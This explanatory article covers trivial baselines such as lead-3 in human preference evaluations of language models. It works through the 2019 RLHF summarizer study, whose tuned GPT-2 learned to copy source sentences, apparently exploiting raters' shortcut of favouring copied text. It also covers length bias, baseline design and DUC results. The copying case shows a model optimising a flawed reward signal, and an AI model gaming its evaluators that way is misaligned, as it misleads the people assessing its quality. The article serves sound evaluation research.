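# Trivial heuristic baselines in human preference evaluations of language models

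## What a preference evaluation measures and what a trivial baseline adds

In a human preference evaluation, or preference evaluation, people read two or more responses to the same request and choose the best one. Researchers use it to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots and automatic summarizers, on tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing a summary or a letter of apology. Automatic scores for such tasks agree poorly with the quality readers perceive, as Lee notes in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026).

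The best-known preference evaluation is Arena, a public website that began as a research project at UC Berkeley in 2023. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. Under the rules published when the site was called LMArena, visitors can also declare a tie or reject both answers. They are not paid, and their votes produce a public leaderboard. According to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), every major AI laboratory uses the site. Other preference evaluations use hired raters and a fixed set of inputs.

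A trivial baseline is a fixed rule that fits in a sentence or a short script and does the task without learning it. For summarizing news, one such rule is "copy the first three sentences of the article." Adding a trivial baseline to a preference evaluation takes little work, and the result can change how one reads all the other results. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a summarizer whose output raters preferred to human-written summaries but not to three copied sentences.

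### From one prompt to a win rate

In a hypothetical evaluation, a company wants to know which of two models, A and B, writes better summaries of long customer emails. It draws 100 emails at random from its archive. Each prompt, the input that both models receive, consists of one email and an instruction to summarize it. A script removes anything that would identify the models and randomizes which summary appears on the left. A person, called the rater, reads the email and both summaries, then picks the better summary or marks a tie. Nobody looks up which model wrote which summary until the voting is over. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes a test that follows this pattern, with responses in random order and a private key that the researchers used only afterwards, to compute the results.

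A's win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters choose its output over B's. If the raters choose A's summary 58 times and B's 32 times, and mark 10 ties, A's win rate depends on how one treats the ties.

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count outright wins only | 58 / 100 | 58% |
| Give each side half of every tie | (58 + 5) / 100 | 63% |
| Leave ties out | 58 / 90 | 64% |

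All of these conventions are in use. Lee leaves ties out, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, count each tie as half a win, and *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) reports both a strict rate that counts only outright wins and a weighted rate that gives partial credit for ties. The choice hardly matters with 10 ties, but with 50 ties, 30 wins and 20 losses, A's win rate would be 30% if only outright wins count, 55% if ties count as half a win and 60% if ties are left out. A reader who didn't know the convention could take the 30% for a heavy loss, even though A won more often than it lost.

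Some researchers, including Ziegler and colleagues, have three raters judge every pair and count the response with at least two votes as the winner. A majority vote removes some noise but also hides disagreement. If two of the three raters prefer A on every email, A's win rate is 100%, even though a third of all votes went to B.

Lee defines the preference margin as p − ½, where p is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers one system's output to the other's. If p = ½, raters are indifferent on average. In the email example, with ties left out, the estimate of p is 0.64 and the estimated margin is 0.14. An estimate of p close to ½ does not establish that two systems are equally good, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference.

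A win rate depends on the opponent as well as the model. A model that wins 64% of its comparisons with a weak rival may lose most of its comparisons with a strong one. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) nevertheless defends the measure, arguing that a win rate against a chosen opponent is the only evaluation based solely on preference data. If that is right, the choice of opponent is part of the measurement and deserves as much care as the choice of raters.

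Raters pick the better of two texts, but both may be bad. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that in the votes developers use for training, the chosen answer is often incorrect and only better than the alternative.

A bare vote also doesn't record the rater's reason, even when researchers tell raters what to look for. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave raters a list of criteria that began with whether the summary represents the post well, continued with clarity and accuracy, and ended with style. Criteria higher on the list carried more weight, but raters had no hard rules for trading one against another. A rater who applied the list conscientiously and a rater who picked the longer text would submit the same form of data, a column of choices between left and right.

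### The usual opponents

Research on training with human preferences often compares tuned models with three opponents. The first is the untuned model, a language model trained on a large body of general text but not yet adapted to the task. A tuned system should at least beat it. The second is a supervised baseline, a model trained to imitate human-written examples of the task without any preference data, which is harder to beat. The third is the examples themselves, called references, which come with the dataset and which researchers treat as good answers.

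A model that copies its teachers perfectly should win about half of its comparisons with them. Nakano and colleagues say that one would not expect imitation alone to bring a win rate above 50%, although a model might exceed that by being less erratic than the people it imitates. A 70% win rate against references is therefore especially appealing, because the system seems to have learned something about quality that the examples alone could not teach.

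How much such a win shows depends on where the references came from, and people often wrote them for another purpose. Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts, with the posters' own summaries as references, and news articles, with the highlights that the news site published alongside each story. Nakano and colleagues, who studied question answering, used the Reddit answer with the most votes. They warned that many of the questions attract only a few low-effort answers, and they put more trust in a second comparison, against answers by people whom they had instructed to meet much the same criteria as the raters applied.

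### How votes become a training target

Developers also use raters' choices to train models, so flaws in those choices matter more. They first collect many comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which predicts which output raters will prefer. It is usually a language model with its last layer altered to produce a single score for each text. In the standard version, which Lambert sets out, if text A has score a and text B has score b, the probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded votes as well as possible. In human-feedback training, often called RLHF, the language model then generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. There is usually a penalty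 for moving far from the starting model, since the scores become unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of text. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a chatbot, along with imitating example answers and practicing on problems whose solutions a program can check.

The reward model learns whatever predicts the votes, whether that is accuracy or length. If raters consistently choose the longer summary, length will raise the score and the tuned model will write longer summaries. The final evaluation may not reveal this, because it often relies on the same group of raters or on people with the same instructions and habits. Ziegler and colleagues, who trained and tested with raters from one company, called the practice "perilous". Good results show that the system fits these raters' judgments, but not whether those judgments capture what the researchers care about.

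### Output baselines and choice rules

Trivial baselines come in two kinds, and they enter an evaluation at different points.

An output baseline produces texts. The standard example is lead-3, which uses the first three sentences of the source as the summary. Raters compare these summaries with other systems' without knowing which system produced them, and their votes give lead-3 a win rate. The company in the example could run lead-3 on its 100 emails in a few seconds, but it would then have to pay for new votes.

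A choice rule predicts which of two texts raters will choose, without producing any text itself. The classic example is "the longer answer wins". The researcher applies the rule to existing votes and compares its accuracy with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

Comparing choice rules can reveal another possible explanation for A's lead. Suppose that, of the 90 emails on which the raters chose a winner, A wrote the longer summary for 66 and won 52 of those comparisons, while B wrote the longer summary for the other 24 and won 18. The totals are still 58 to 32. The rule "the longer answer wins" is right in 52 + 18 = 70 of the 90 cases, or 78%, while the rule "A wins" is right in 58, or 64%. Length thus predicts the vote better than the model's identity does, and B usually won when its summary was longer. This does not prove that raters cared about length, since a longer summary may also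 have covered more of the email. But it is no longer obvious that A won 64% of the comparisons because it is the better summarizer.

Unlike with an untuned model or a supervised baseline, we know exactly what both kinds do. Lead-3 copies the first three sentences of each article, so when it wins a comparison, we already know how it made its summaries, whereas we would have to investigate what a supervised baseline had done well.

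### The argument for including one

Suppose now that the company's staff once wrote a summary of every email, and that these serve as references. Model A beats them in 70 comparisons out of 100. The company would like to conclude that A summarizes well. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A's win over the references supports "A does the task well" only if the raters rewarded doing the task well.
2. The votes cannot establish that premise by themselves, because they come without reasons.
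3. A rule that plainly cannot do the task, or does only a sliver of it, puts the premise to the test. If raters reward doing the task well, and the references do it well, the rule should lose to them.
4. If the rule beats the references too, beating them does not require doing the task well, and A's win needs another explanation.

Lead-3's win weakens the evidence that A is a good summarizer. Suppose the company had expected a good summarizer to beat the references in nine evaluations out of ten and a poor one to do so in only one out of ten. A's win would then multiply the odds that A is good by nine. But lead-3 also beat the references, in 66 comparisons out of 100. If lead-3 is a poor summarizer, one in ten was much too low an estimate for poor summarizers in general. If the company raises that estimate to six in ten, A's win still increases the odds, but only by a factor of 1.5.

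Comparing A directly with lead-3 tests whether A offers raters anything beyond what lead-3 already gives them. A system can beat the references by a wide margin and still fail to beat lead-3.

The company learns less if lead-3 loses to the references. That result rules out a preference for copied opening sentences as what decides the votes, but raters may still be swayed by a confident tone or a tidy layout, which lead-3 could not have exposed.

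If a trivial baseline beats the references, then, barring chance or clerical error, at least one of three beliefs is false: that raters choose the text that does the task better, that the references do the task well, or that the baseline does it badly. Each belief, if false, would explain the result differently.

If raters did not choose the text that does the task better, they probably took a shortcut by rewarding a feature that is quick to check instead of the quality they were asked about. For example, they might reward sentences copied word for word from the source, because judging whether a paraphrase is faithful takes careful reading. This is the most damaging explanation for a developer, since a reward model trained on such votes will reward the same feature, and the system will learn to produce it.

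Or perhaps the references were poor. In that case the votes are sound and A did write better summaries than the staff, but almost anyone would have. The company would then need better references or something else to compare A against.

The simple rule may also be a good solution. Reporters usually put the main facts of a story at the top, and people who write emails sometimes do the same, so copying the first three sentences can give readers a good summary. In that case, the raters and the references may both be sound, and the task was easier than assumed. This explanation is less plausible for rules that do less. "The customer has written to us about a problem" is not a good summary of 100 different emails, so if that sentence won, the raters or the references would probably be at fault.

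More than one of these explanations can also be true at once, for different emails or even for the same one. A 66% win rate for lead-3 is compatible with any of them, so to tell them apart the company has to look at evidence other than the vote count, starting with the emails and summaries.

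## The 2019 summarizer that beat human summaries and lost to copying

In September 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI published one of the first attempts to tune a large language model on people's choices between texts. Most earlier research on learning from human judgments had used simple simulated environments, such as Atari games. The team started from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had introduced that year.

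The 2019 study covered four tasks. In two of them, the model continued a passage from a novel, with a happy tone in one and vivid physical detail in the other. Both were easy to learn. Raters preferred the model tuned on 5,000 human choices to the untuned one in 88% of comparisons for happiness and 86% for vividness.

The other two tasks were summarization, and they took far more data. One used TL;DR (short for "too long; didn't read"), a dataset of Reddit posts, and the other used CNN/Daily Mail, a dataset of news articles. The reference summaries were the posters' own summaries for TL;DR and the news highlights for CNN/Daily Mail, as in the later study by Stiennon and colleagues.

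### How raters trained the model

The researchers cut each post or article to at most 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 375 words, added "TL;DR:" at the end, and had the model write a summary of up to 75 tokens. A rater read the source and four summaries and picked the best. Showing four summaries instead of two uses the rater's time better because most of the work is reading the article. The raters were freelancers working through Scale AI, a data-labeling company. The researchers trained the main model for each dataset on 60,000 of these choices.

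With four options instead of two, the reward model predicts the probability that raters choose each summary by dividing the exponential of its score by the sum of all four exponentials. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 would give probabilities of about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%.

GPT-2 then wrote two million practice summaries, while an algorithm adjusted it to earn a higher reward:

reward = r − β log(π / ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score, and π and ρ are the probabilities that the model in training and the untuned model give to the summary. The second term penalizes moving away from the untuned model, and β sets the size of the penalty. The researchers used 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts. If training had made a news summary a thousand times more likely, the penalty would be about 0.7. Scores for the untuned model's summaries had a standard deviation of 1, so a feature that raters liked a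 lot could outweigh that penalty.

The raters judged the model's latest summaries while it was training, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times on the growing set of choices. This arrangement, called online data collection, made it hard to catch careless raters because Scale had to return each answer within about half an hour. Scale mixed in test questions on which several trusted raters had agreed, and removed freelancers who did badly. But the test questions used summaries from the untuned model, so they looked less like the real questions as training went on. By the time Scale identified a poor rater, the researchers might already have trained the reward model on that person's choices.

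The short written instructions told raters that a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. A bad summary contained information that was not in the text or, for news, quotations that did not appear there word for word. The instructions did not discourage copying, and a summary made of copied sentences could hardly have either fault. Ziegler and colleagues write that they also told raters to penalize redundancy. The printed instructions don't mention this, but raters may have learned to do so from the roughly 100 example comparisons the researchers supplied.

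### The final test

For each pair of systems, the researchers drew 1,024 articles from the test data and had both systems summarize them. Three raters, again from Scale and given the same instructions, picked the better summary of each article, and the majority decided. The percentages below are the share of articles the first system won.

| Comparison | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model against untuned model | 96% | 91% |
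| Tuned model against supervised baseline | 97% | 80% |
| Tuned model against references | 96% | 84% |
| Tuned model against lead-3 | 45% | 40% |
| Lead-3 against supervised baseline | 97% | 89% |
| Lead-3 against references | 97% | 89% |

The supervised baseline started from the same version of GPT-2. The researchers trimmed lead-3 the same way as the models' summaries, which occasionally left it with only two sentences. This kept it from beating the tuned model just by being longer.

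Lead-3 has the same results against the supervised baseline as against the references, which is either a coincidence or an error in the published table. The win rates are also noisy. On Reddit posts, a model that had learned from 30,000 choices beat the main model in 60% of comparisons. But this noise is too small to overturn the main findings about the references, which lost to both the tuned model and lead-3 by very large margins.

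### What the model had learned to do

Ziegler and colleagues found the 96% win rate over human-written summaries worrying and looked at how the tuned model wrote. It mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Their combined model, which first imitated the references and then learned from 60,000 choices, copied much less. The next table lists the copying figures and the number of accurate summaries, those that made only statements the source supports. The researchers judged accuracy themselves, on 30 articles from each dataset.

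| System | Copied sentences, TL;DR | Copied sentences, CNN/Daily Mail | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 4% | 8% | 6/30 | 6/30 |
| Supervised baseline | 3% | 16% | 8/30 | 19/30 |
| Combined model | 6% | 30% | 11/30 | 20/30 |
| Tuned model | 71% | 98% | 26/30 | 29/30 |
| References | 1% | 3% | no count | no count |

The supervised baseline and the combined model paraphrased badly, often swapping names or merging sentences in ways that changed the meaning. The tuned model avoided these mistakes by copying almost all of its text from the source.

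Before tuning, GPT-2 already copied about one sentence in 12 on news and one in 27 on Reddit posts, though nobody had designed it to copy. The copied sentences were accurate, while much of what it composed itself was false, so even a careful rater had reason to choose summaries that contained them. The reward model learned to score such summaries higher, and training made copying more common in the summaries that raters compared in the next round.

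The tuned model rarely copied certain kinds of openings. Its summaries of news articles began with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when those words included a colon, as in "Winner: Simon Wood took home the TV crown". On Reddit posts, the rate was 28% overall and 0.2% for posts that opened with "hi", "so" or a similar word. Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers" for this reason, but they couldn't show that the raters had taught the model to skip such openings, because the untuned model skipped them too.

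### Two explanations

Copying may be the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers had asked raters to penalize inaccuracy but had said nothing against copying, and GPT-2 usually got something wrong when it paraphrased. If that is why the model copied, the votes were sound, and copying was a legitimate, if dull, way to win them.

Data from much newer models support the idea that copying is safer. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) uses 131,087 sentences from RAGTruth, a collection of answers that language models wrote from source documents. Human annotators marked errors in 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of sentences the models wrote themselves. The error rate falls steadily as the share of copied text rises, from 13.7% in the tenth of sentences with the least copying to 0.6% in the tenth with the most.

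Accuracy can explain why the tuned model beat the untuned model and the supervised baseline, but it less easily explains why it beat the human-written references. In OpenAI's post about the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers say that they disagreed with the raters, and that they found the references accurate and better than the copied summaries at conveying the overall message. If raters had only been avoiding errors, accurate references should have done about as well as the copied summaries.

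Ziegler and colleagues therefore suspected that some raters were checking for copying as a shortcut. According to OpenAI, raters wanted to work quickly and could do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." The researchers blamed their own quality control for failing to detect this. They planned to collect choices in large batches, which would leave more time for checks, and Stiennon and colleagues did so in the 2020 follow-up.

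The suspected rule fits all the results. It predicts that the tuned model and lead-3 will both beat the references, which hardly copy, as well as the combined model, and they did. Against the combined model, the tuned model won 80% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 74% on news, and lead-3 won 75% and 85%. Raters following the rule would have no basis for choosing between two summaries that both copy, so it also predicts a much closer contest between the tuned model and lead-3.

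But most of these results fit a preference for accuracy just as well, because the systems that copied most were also the most accurate. Only the references in the test were, in the researchers' opinion, both accurate and freshly worded. The case against the raters therefore depends heavily on whether the references were good. The researchers support this with their own reading and some samples, but they don't give a count like the one they made for the models. They also don't report how long the raters took or what reasons the raters gave.

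Some references were bad. In one sample, a Reddit user writes at length about the musician Emma Blackery, whose songs nearly make them cry. The user's own summary reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The tuned model skips an opening remark about YouTube and copies several sentences about the user's deep love of the music, which a rater could prefer to the reference without using a shortcut.

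In the news samples, it's easier to see why the researchers preferred the references. For a story about the boxers Floyd Mayweather and Manny Pacquiao, the tuned model copied the first two sentences, the second of which is about Mayweather's extravagant lifestyle and undefeated record. The reference covers a photograph from Mayweather's training camp, a film star's visit to Pacquiao, and the date and value of the fight.

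The test's design may also have put the references at a disadvantage. Many news stories are longer than the 500 tokens the researchers kept, but the highlights were written for the full story. A reference could mention something from the part that was cut, and a rater following the instructions would have marked it down for adding information. Similarly, a Reddit user could include a detail from memory that wasn't in the post. Lead-3 can't make either mistake because it only copies from the text. Ziegler and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, which would explain some of the references' losses even if the raters were careful.

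### How far the researchers and raters agreed

The researchers disagreed with the raters about more than the references. They measured how often two people picked the same summary out of four, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. Two researchers agreed on about 60% of TL;DR questions. A researcher and a rater agreed on 46%, according to the paper's main text.

That last figure is probably wrong. A table in the appendix lists agreement between researchers and raters as 38%, with a margin of 5 points, and agreement among raters as 46%. The main text's figure for happy continuations also matches the table's figure for agreement among raters, so someone seems to have read the wrong row.

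If the table is right, raters agreed with each other on summaries more often than they agreed with the researchers, but on happy continuations they agreed with the researchers 44% of the time and with each other 38%. A habit in judging summaries that the raters shared and the researchers lacked could explain this pattern. The evidence is weak, because the researchers labeled only 100 questions and the differences could be due to chance. The sample also contained only the untuned model's outputs, so it provides little evidence of how people judged summaries once models were mostly copying.

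The 60% figure shows that the researchers' own judgment was not a precise standard either. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) cites it as evidence that researchers don't necessarily agree on how to judge a summary, and proposes having more researchers rate summaries that the hired raters have already judged. In the 2019 study, this could have shown whether people outside the team also preferred the references.

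Ziegler and colleagues thought the task was part of the problem. The four summaries often had different flaws, so a rater had to decide whether a missing point was worse than a clumsy sentence or a small error. The researchers suggested asking raters to describe or correct a summary's flaws. Two people who disagree about which flaw is worst may still agree that both are real. With written descriptions, the researchers would also have had the raters' reasons instead of having to guess them from the votes.

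### The results without lead-3

If the researchers had compared the tuned model only with the usual alternatives, raters would have preferred it to the untuned model, the supervised baseline and the references by wide margins on both datasets. A reader could easily have concluded that training on 60,000 choices had made a small language model a better summarizer than the people who wrote the references.

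There would still have been some warning signs, such as the tuned model's lower scores on ROUGE, an automatic metric that counts the word sequences a summary shares with the reference. On news, the tuned model averaged 28.7 across three versions of ROUGE, while the supervised baseline averaged 31.1. The tuned model also scored slightly lower on Reddit posts.

But a reader in 2019 had good reasons to trust the raters over ROUGE. ROUGE measures how closely a summary resembles the references, so a high score doesn't show that a summary is good if the references are poor. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) compared several versions of ROUGE with human ratings of 2,500 news summaries and found rank correlations of only 0.26 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, covered the OpenAI experiment,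 its editor, Rohin Shah, singled out the human evaluation for praise as much more robust than any automated measure.

Without the lead-3 baseline, the copying figures would have been another warning, but they could have been interpreted favorably. Picking sentences from an article is a respectable way to summarize it, and the model seemed to pick with some care, since it skipped greetings. One could have argued that it had learned to find the important sentences and that raters rewarded it for this.

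Lead-3 copies the first three sentences of a post, including any greeting. About one Reddit post in eight began with one of the opening words that the tuned model avoided, yet Lead-3 won 55% of its comparisons with the tuned model on Reddit. Whatever skill the tuned model had in choosing sentences, it did not win more votes overall than copying the first three.

On news, the tuned model and lead-3 must often have produced nearly the same summary. For a story about a solar-powered plane stuck in China, the tuned model copied only the article's first two sentences, and lead-3 would have begun with the same two. If the two systems had written identical summaries for half of the articles, the votes on those would have split evenly. The tuned model's 40% overall would then mean it won only 30% of the comparisons where the summaries differed.

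Ziegler and colleagues trained and tested their model with the same pool of raters, a "perilous" practice that led them to print sample summaries so that readers could judge for themselves. The tuned model's wins alone can't show whether it had learned some subtle quirk in how the raters worked from their 60,000 choices. Lead-3 also helps here because it had learned nothing from the raters and still beat the references by at least as much, so a one-sentence rule was enough to produce what the raters liked.

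The experiment sounds much less impressive given the lead-3 results. According to the Alignment Newsletter, the model had needed 60,000 human judgments "to perform similarly to a simple baseline".

A study by Böhm and colleagues from the same month lacked that comparison. They also trained summarizers on a reward learned from human ratings, using CNN/Daily Mail. One of their systems built its summaries by selecting sentences from the article. Besides the learned reward, it received a bonus of 0.5 for each of the article's first three sentences that it selected. They chose 0.5 after trying bonuses from 0.1 to 0.9 and inspecting the summaries.

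Five people then rated this system and two earlier ones on 30 articles, on a scale from 1 to 3. The new system averaged 2.52 and the others 2.27 and 1.66, and it had the highest rating on 70% of the articles. The test included neither lead-3 nor the references. Because the new system had an explicit bonus for behaving like lead-3, it is unclear how much of its advantage came from the learned reward and how much from the bonus. The learned reward does seem to have helped in a second test, on 20 articles, with a different system for which the researchers describe no such bonus. Training that system on the learned reward produced the better-rated summary on 75% of articles, compared with 15% for training it on ROUGE. This test also left out lead-3, so we don't know whether raters would have liked three copied sentences just as much.

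Ziegler and colleagues left a similar gap in their own paper. Their tests of happy and vivid continuations included the untuned model and a model trained on the scores of a program that recognizes positive product reviews, but no trivial baseline. In one sample, three people walk up to the counter of a police station, and somebody smiles in all three of the tuned model's continuations. The researchers did not test a fixed continuation such as "Everyone smiled happily."

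## How to choose a baseline

"Everyone smiled happily" is an easy baseline to think of because the raters had only one quality to look for. Summaries and answers to questions have many more possible baselines, and testing each one requires a new batch of votes. To narrow them down, a researcher can state the claim that the evaluation should support, list the shortcuts a hurried rater could take, and write the simplest rule that exploits each shortcut. The researcher can then make the rule's output match the systems' outputs in length and appearance.

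### From a claim to a rule

The right trivial alternative depends on the claim. Suppose the company in the email example wants to claim that support staff can learn what each customer wants from model A's summaries. Lead-3 is a fair test of that claim because it copies the first three sentences regardless of what the customer wants. If the company only wants to claim that a new prompt improved A's summaries, the trivial alternative is A without the new prompt.

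To find the shortcuts raters might take, a researcher can imagine one who is paid per comparison and has 40 left to do. In ten seconds, that rater can see whether a summary copies sentences from the email, whether anything looks wrong, whether it reads smoothly, how long it is, and whether it has bullet points. The researcher can also judge 20 pairs as fast as possible and note what decided each choice.

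Ideally, each rule exploits only one shortcut. Lead-3 is not that specific, because it copies text and takes it from the top, where the main facts often are. A rule that copies sentences from random places tests copying alone. If both rules beat the references, raters probably like copied text wherever it comes from. If only lead-3 does, the position of the sentences matters, and lead-3 may be a decent summarizer.

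In the table, k is the number of sentences to copy, so lead-3 is lead-k with k = 3.

| Suspected shortcut | Baseline | How to build it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied text looks accurate | Lead-k | Copy the first k sentences of the source |
| Copied text looks accurate | Random-k | Copy k random sentences, in their original order |
| Copied text looks accurate | Title | Copy the title or subject line |
| A vague answer gives no cause for complaint | Constant answer | Give every input the same cautious reply |
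| Fluent text sounds competent | Template | Insert a keyword from the input into a fixed text |
| Fluent text sounds competent | Random retrieved answer | Use a well-written answer to a different question |
| A long answer looks thorough | Padded answer | Take an existing model's answer and repeat its points in other words |
| A tidy layout looks well organized | Reformatted answer | Take an existing model's answer and add headings and bullets |

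Unlike the other baselines, the padded and reformatted answers contain a real model's work, so beating the references with them would prove little. It is more useful to compare them with the same model's unedited answers, which differ only in the feature that the researcher suspects.

A constant answer needs to be chosen carefully, because a poor one will lose even if raters do reward vagueness. In tests with an answer key, the best constant is the most common correct answer. For several sets of questions, *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) takes the most common correct answer from a separate set of questions and, for comparison, from the test itself. On one task, always choosing the same label was right 82% of the time, so a model with that accuracy might have learned nothing. Always choosing the same letter was right about half the time, because the order of the options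 varied.

A preference evaluation has no answer key, so the researcher has to write a baseline sentence and guess how raters will react to it. The researcher can try several sentences on spare inputs first, but should collect the final votes on fresh inputs, because the sentence that scored best in the trial will have done so partly by luck.

### Matching the output

If a baseline is much longer or shorter than the other outputs, its win rate reflects that difference as well as the heuristic. Ziegler and colleagues avoided this by trimming lead-3 the same way as the models' summaries, but other tasks need other limits. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) lists three ways to set the length of a lead baseline: the first 75 characters, the first n words, or a fixed percentage of the source. For a dataset whose reference summaries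 average eight words, researchers commonly use the first eight words of the source.

When sources vary in length, k can vary with them. In *On the State of German (Abstractive) Text Summarization*, Aumiller, Fan and Gertz (2023) set k to the number of sentences in the source divided by the average compression ratio, which is how many times longer the sources in the training data are than their summaries. With a ratio of 10, a 40-sentence email gets a four-sentence lead.

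The two baselines can score very differently. On European Union legal acts, whose summaries are usually 600 to 800 words long, lead-3 scored 3.3 out of 100 on ROUGE-1 and the adjusted lead scored 39.4. A learned system that scored 20 would have had six times the score of lead-3 but only about half that of the adjusted lead. On German news, lead-3 scored higher, with 18.9 against 15.1. Aumiller and colleagues therefore recommend reporting several baselines.

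Unequal lengths also make human judgments hard to interpret. In *Ranking Sentences for Extractive Summarization with Reinforcement Learning* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018), five people ranked four summaries of each of 20 news articles. One summary was the lead, which averaged 106 words, and another came from an earlier system, whose summaries averaged 62. People ranked the lead first 11% of the time and the earlier system first 14% of the time. But when other people answered questions about an article using only a summary, they got 36% right with the lead and 29% with the earlier system. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers guessed that the lead was more informative and that people preferred shorter summaries. If the summaries had been the same length, a preference for shorter ones could not have affected the rankings.

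Another option is to ask raters to allow for length. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), raters picked the summary that made better use of its length, as if a 100-token summary had a budget of 100 tokens and a 200-token summary had a budget of 200. The researchers found no significant effect of length on quality. But they also cut off any summary that exceeded a hard limit before raters saw it, so the excess text couldn't sway even a hurried rater who ignored the instruction.

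The baseline should also look like the other outputs. If the systems write in plain paragraphs and complete sentences, the baseline should too, because a summary that stops mid-sentence is easy to recognize as mechanical. Matching the style is harder when the source is not written prose. *TREC 2020 Podcasts Track Overview* (2021) describes a baseline that used an automatic transcript of a podcast's first minute. Such a transcript may lose to a written summary just because it reads like speech, even if it contains the right information.

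### What the choice of baseline changed at DUC

The Document Understanding Conferences (DUC) were a series of US government-sponsored evaluations in which research groups ran their summarizers on the same news articles. They included simple baselines from the start in 2001. Nenkova (2005) compiled the results in *Automatic Text Summarization of Newswire*.

The main measure was coverage. A human judge split a person's summary into clauses and estimated how much of each clause's content another summary expressed. From 2002, the scale ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and a summary's coverage was the average over all clauses. Coverage measures overlap with one person's summary. It ignores readability, and the judges did not say which summary they preferred.

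In 2001 and 2002, one of the tasks was to summarize a single article in 100 words, and the baseline was the article's first 100 words. No system significantly outperformed it in either year. The coverage scores for 2002 were as follows:

| Summarizer | Coverage |
|---|---|
| First 100 words | 0.37 |
| 13 automatic systems | 0.06 to 0.39 |
| 10 human summarizers | 0.46 to 0.57 |

The system with the highest score was significantly better than seven of the 12 other systems, and the baseline, which was just the first 100 words, was significantly better than the same seven. Without the baseline, the top system's result would have looked like a good result for a well-designed system.

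Eight of the ten human summarizers did significantly better than the baseline, so it was possible to improve on the opening of a news story, and coverage could detect the improvement. If people had also failed to beat the baseline, the reason could have been a flawed measure or a lack of room for improvement. In a later test, reported in *Neural Summarization by Extracting Sentences and Words* (Cheng and Lapata, 2016), people ranked six summaries of each of 20 articles from the 2002 set. On average they preferred the human-written summaries to the leads, with mean ranks of 2.51 and 3.27, where 1 is best.

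The organizers replaced the 100-word task in 2003 with one that asked for about ten words. Lin and Hovy write in *The Potential and Limitations of Automatic Sentence Extraction for Summarization* that the results had led people to believe leads were as good as one could get for single news articles. They tested that belief on articles from 2001 with at most 30 sentences, by trying every combination of sentences that came to about 100 words and keeping the one that shared the most words with a human summary. These extracts scored 0.65 on word overlap, compared with 0.456 for the lead and 0.465 for one of the best systems. No real system could pick sentences this way, because it would need to see the human summary first, but the gap shows that much better selections existed than the ones the systems found.

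DUC 2001 also had a task with several articles about the same event, for which there were two baselines. One took the opening of the most recent article. The other took the first sentence of each article, in chronological order, until it reached the length limit. Eight of the 12 systems significantly outperformed the opening of the latest article, but only one outperformed the collected first sentences.

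Two thirds of the systems beat the baseline taken from the latest article, but almost none beat the one made of first sentences. If the organizers had included only one baseline, their conclusion would have depended on which they chose. The choice also mattered in 2003, when the systems had to summarize several articles with a focus on a given topic. Four systems beat the opening of one article, but only one beat the collected first sentences.

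The weaker baseline, the opening of the latest article, remained in official use for years. In *Experiments in Newswire Summarisation*, Mackie, McCreadie and colleagues compared it with random sentences on data from 2008, averaging over 100 random summaries for each topic. On ROUGE-1, the opening of the latest article scored 29.7 and the random sentences 29.8. Taking sentences from the top of every article in turn scored 33.2. A random baseline takes little effort to include and can show that another baseline is hardly better than random selection.

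Mackie and colleagues improved the lead baseline further by skipping sentences that repeated earlier ones. On the 2004 data, their best version did not differ significantly from five standard summarization methods on the metric they preferred. But a baseline with such additions is less useful for studying raters, because if it wins, raters may have liked the copying, the spread across articles or the lack of repetition. The simplest baseline is therefore the better choice for learning what raters reward, though a researcher who wants to know whether a new system is worth having should compare it with the strongest alternative that is easy to run.

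A 2003 DUC task also shows a problem with using titles as baselines. The task was to write headlines for single articles, and the baseline was the article's own headline. It had higher coverage than 12 of the 13 systems, and only five of the ten human summarizers did better. That is unsurprising, because a person had written the headline to tell readers what the story was about. Copying it takes no skill, but the text is effectively another reference. The subject line of a customer email ("Question" or "Re: Re: order") is a more trivial baseline.

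### Why the lead is strong in news

News stories usually put the most newsworthy facts first, followed by details and background, a structure journalists call the inverted pyramid. To measure how closely articles follow it, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, in *Neural Text Summarization*, had people mark the most important sentences in 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. Nearly 60% of the marked material was in the first third of the article, about 25% in the second and 15% in the last. They point out that books and legal documents lack this structure.

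*Content Selection in Deep Learning Models of Summarization* (Kedzie, McKeown and Daumé, 2018) compared the lead with 12 versions of a learned system that selects sentences. The table shows scores on ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs.

| Source | Lead | Best learned system |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 24.4 | 25.6 |
| New York Times | 32.3 | 35.9 |
| DUC 2002 | 21.5 | 23.1 |
| Personal stories on Reddit | 10.9 | 13.6 |
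| Medical articles | 9.3 | 17.7 |
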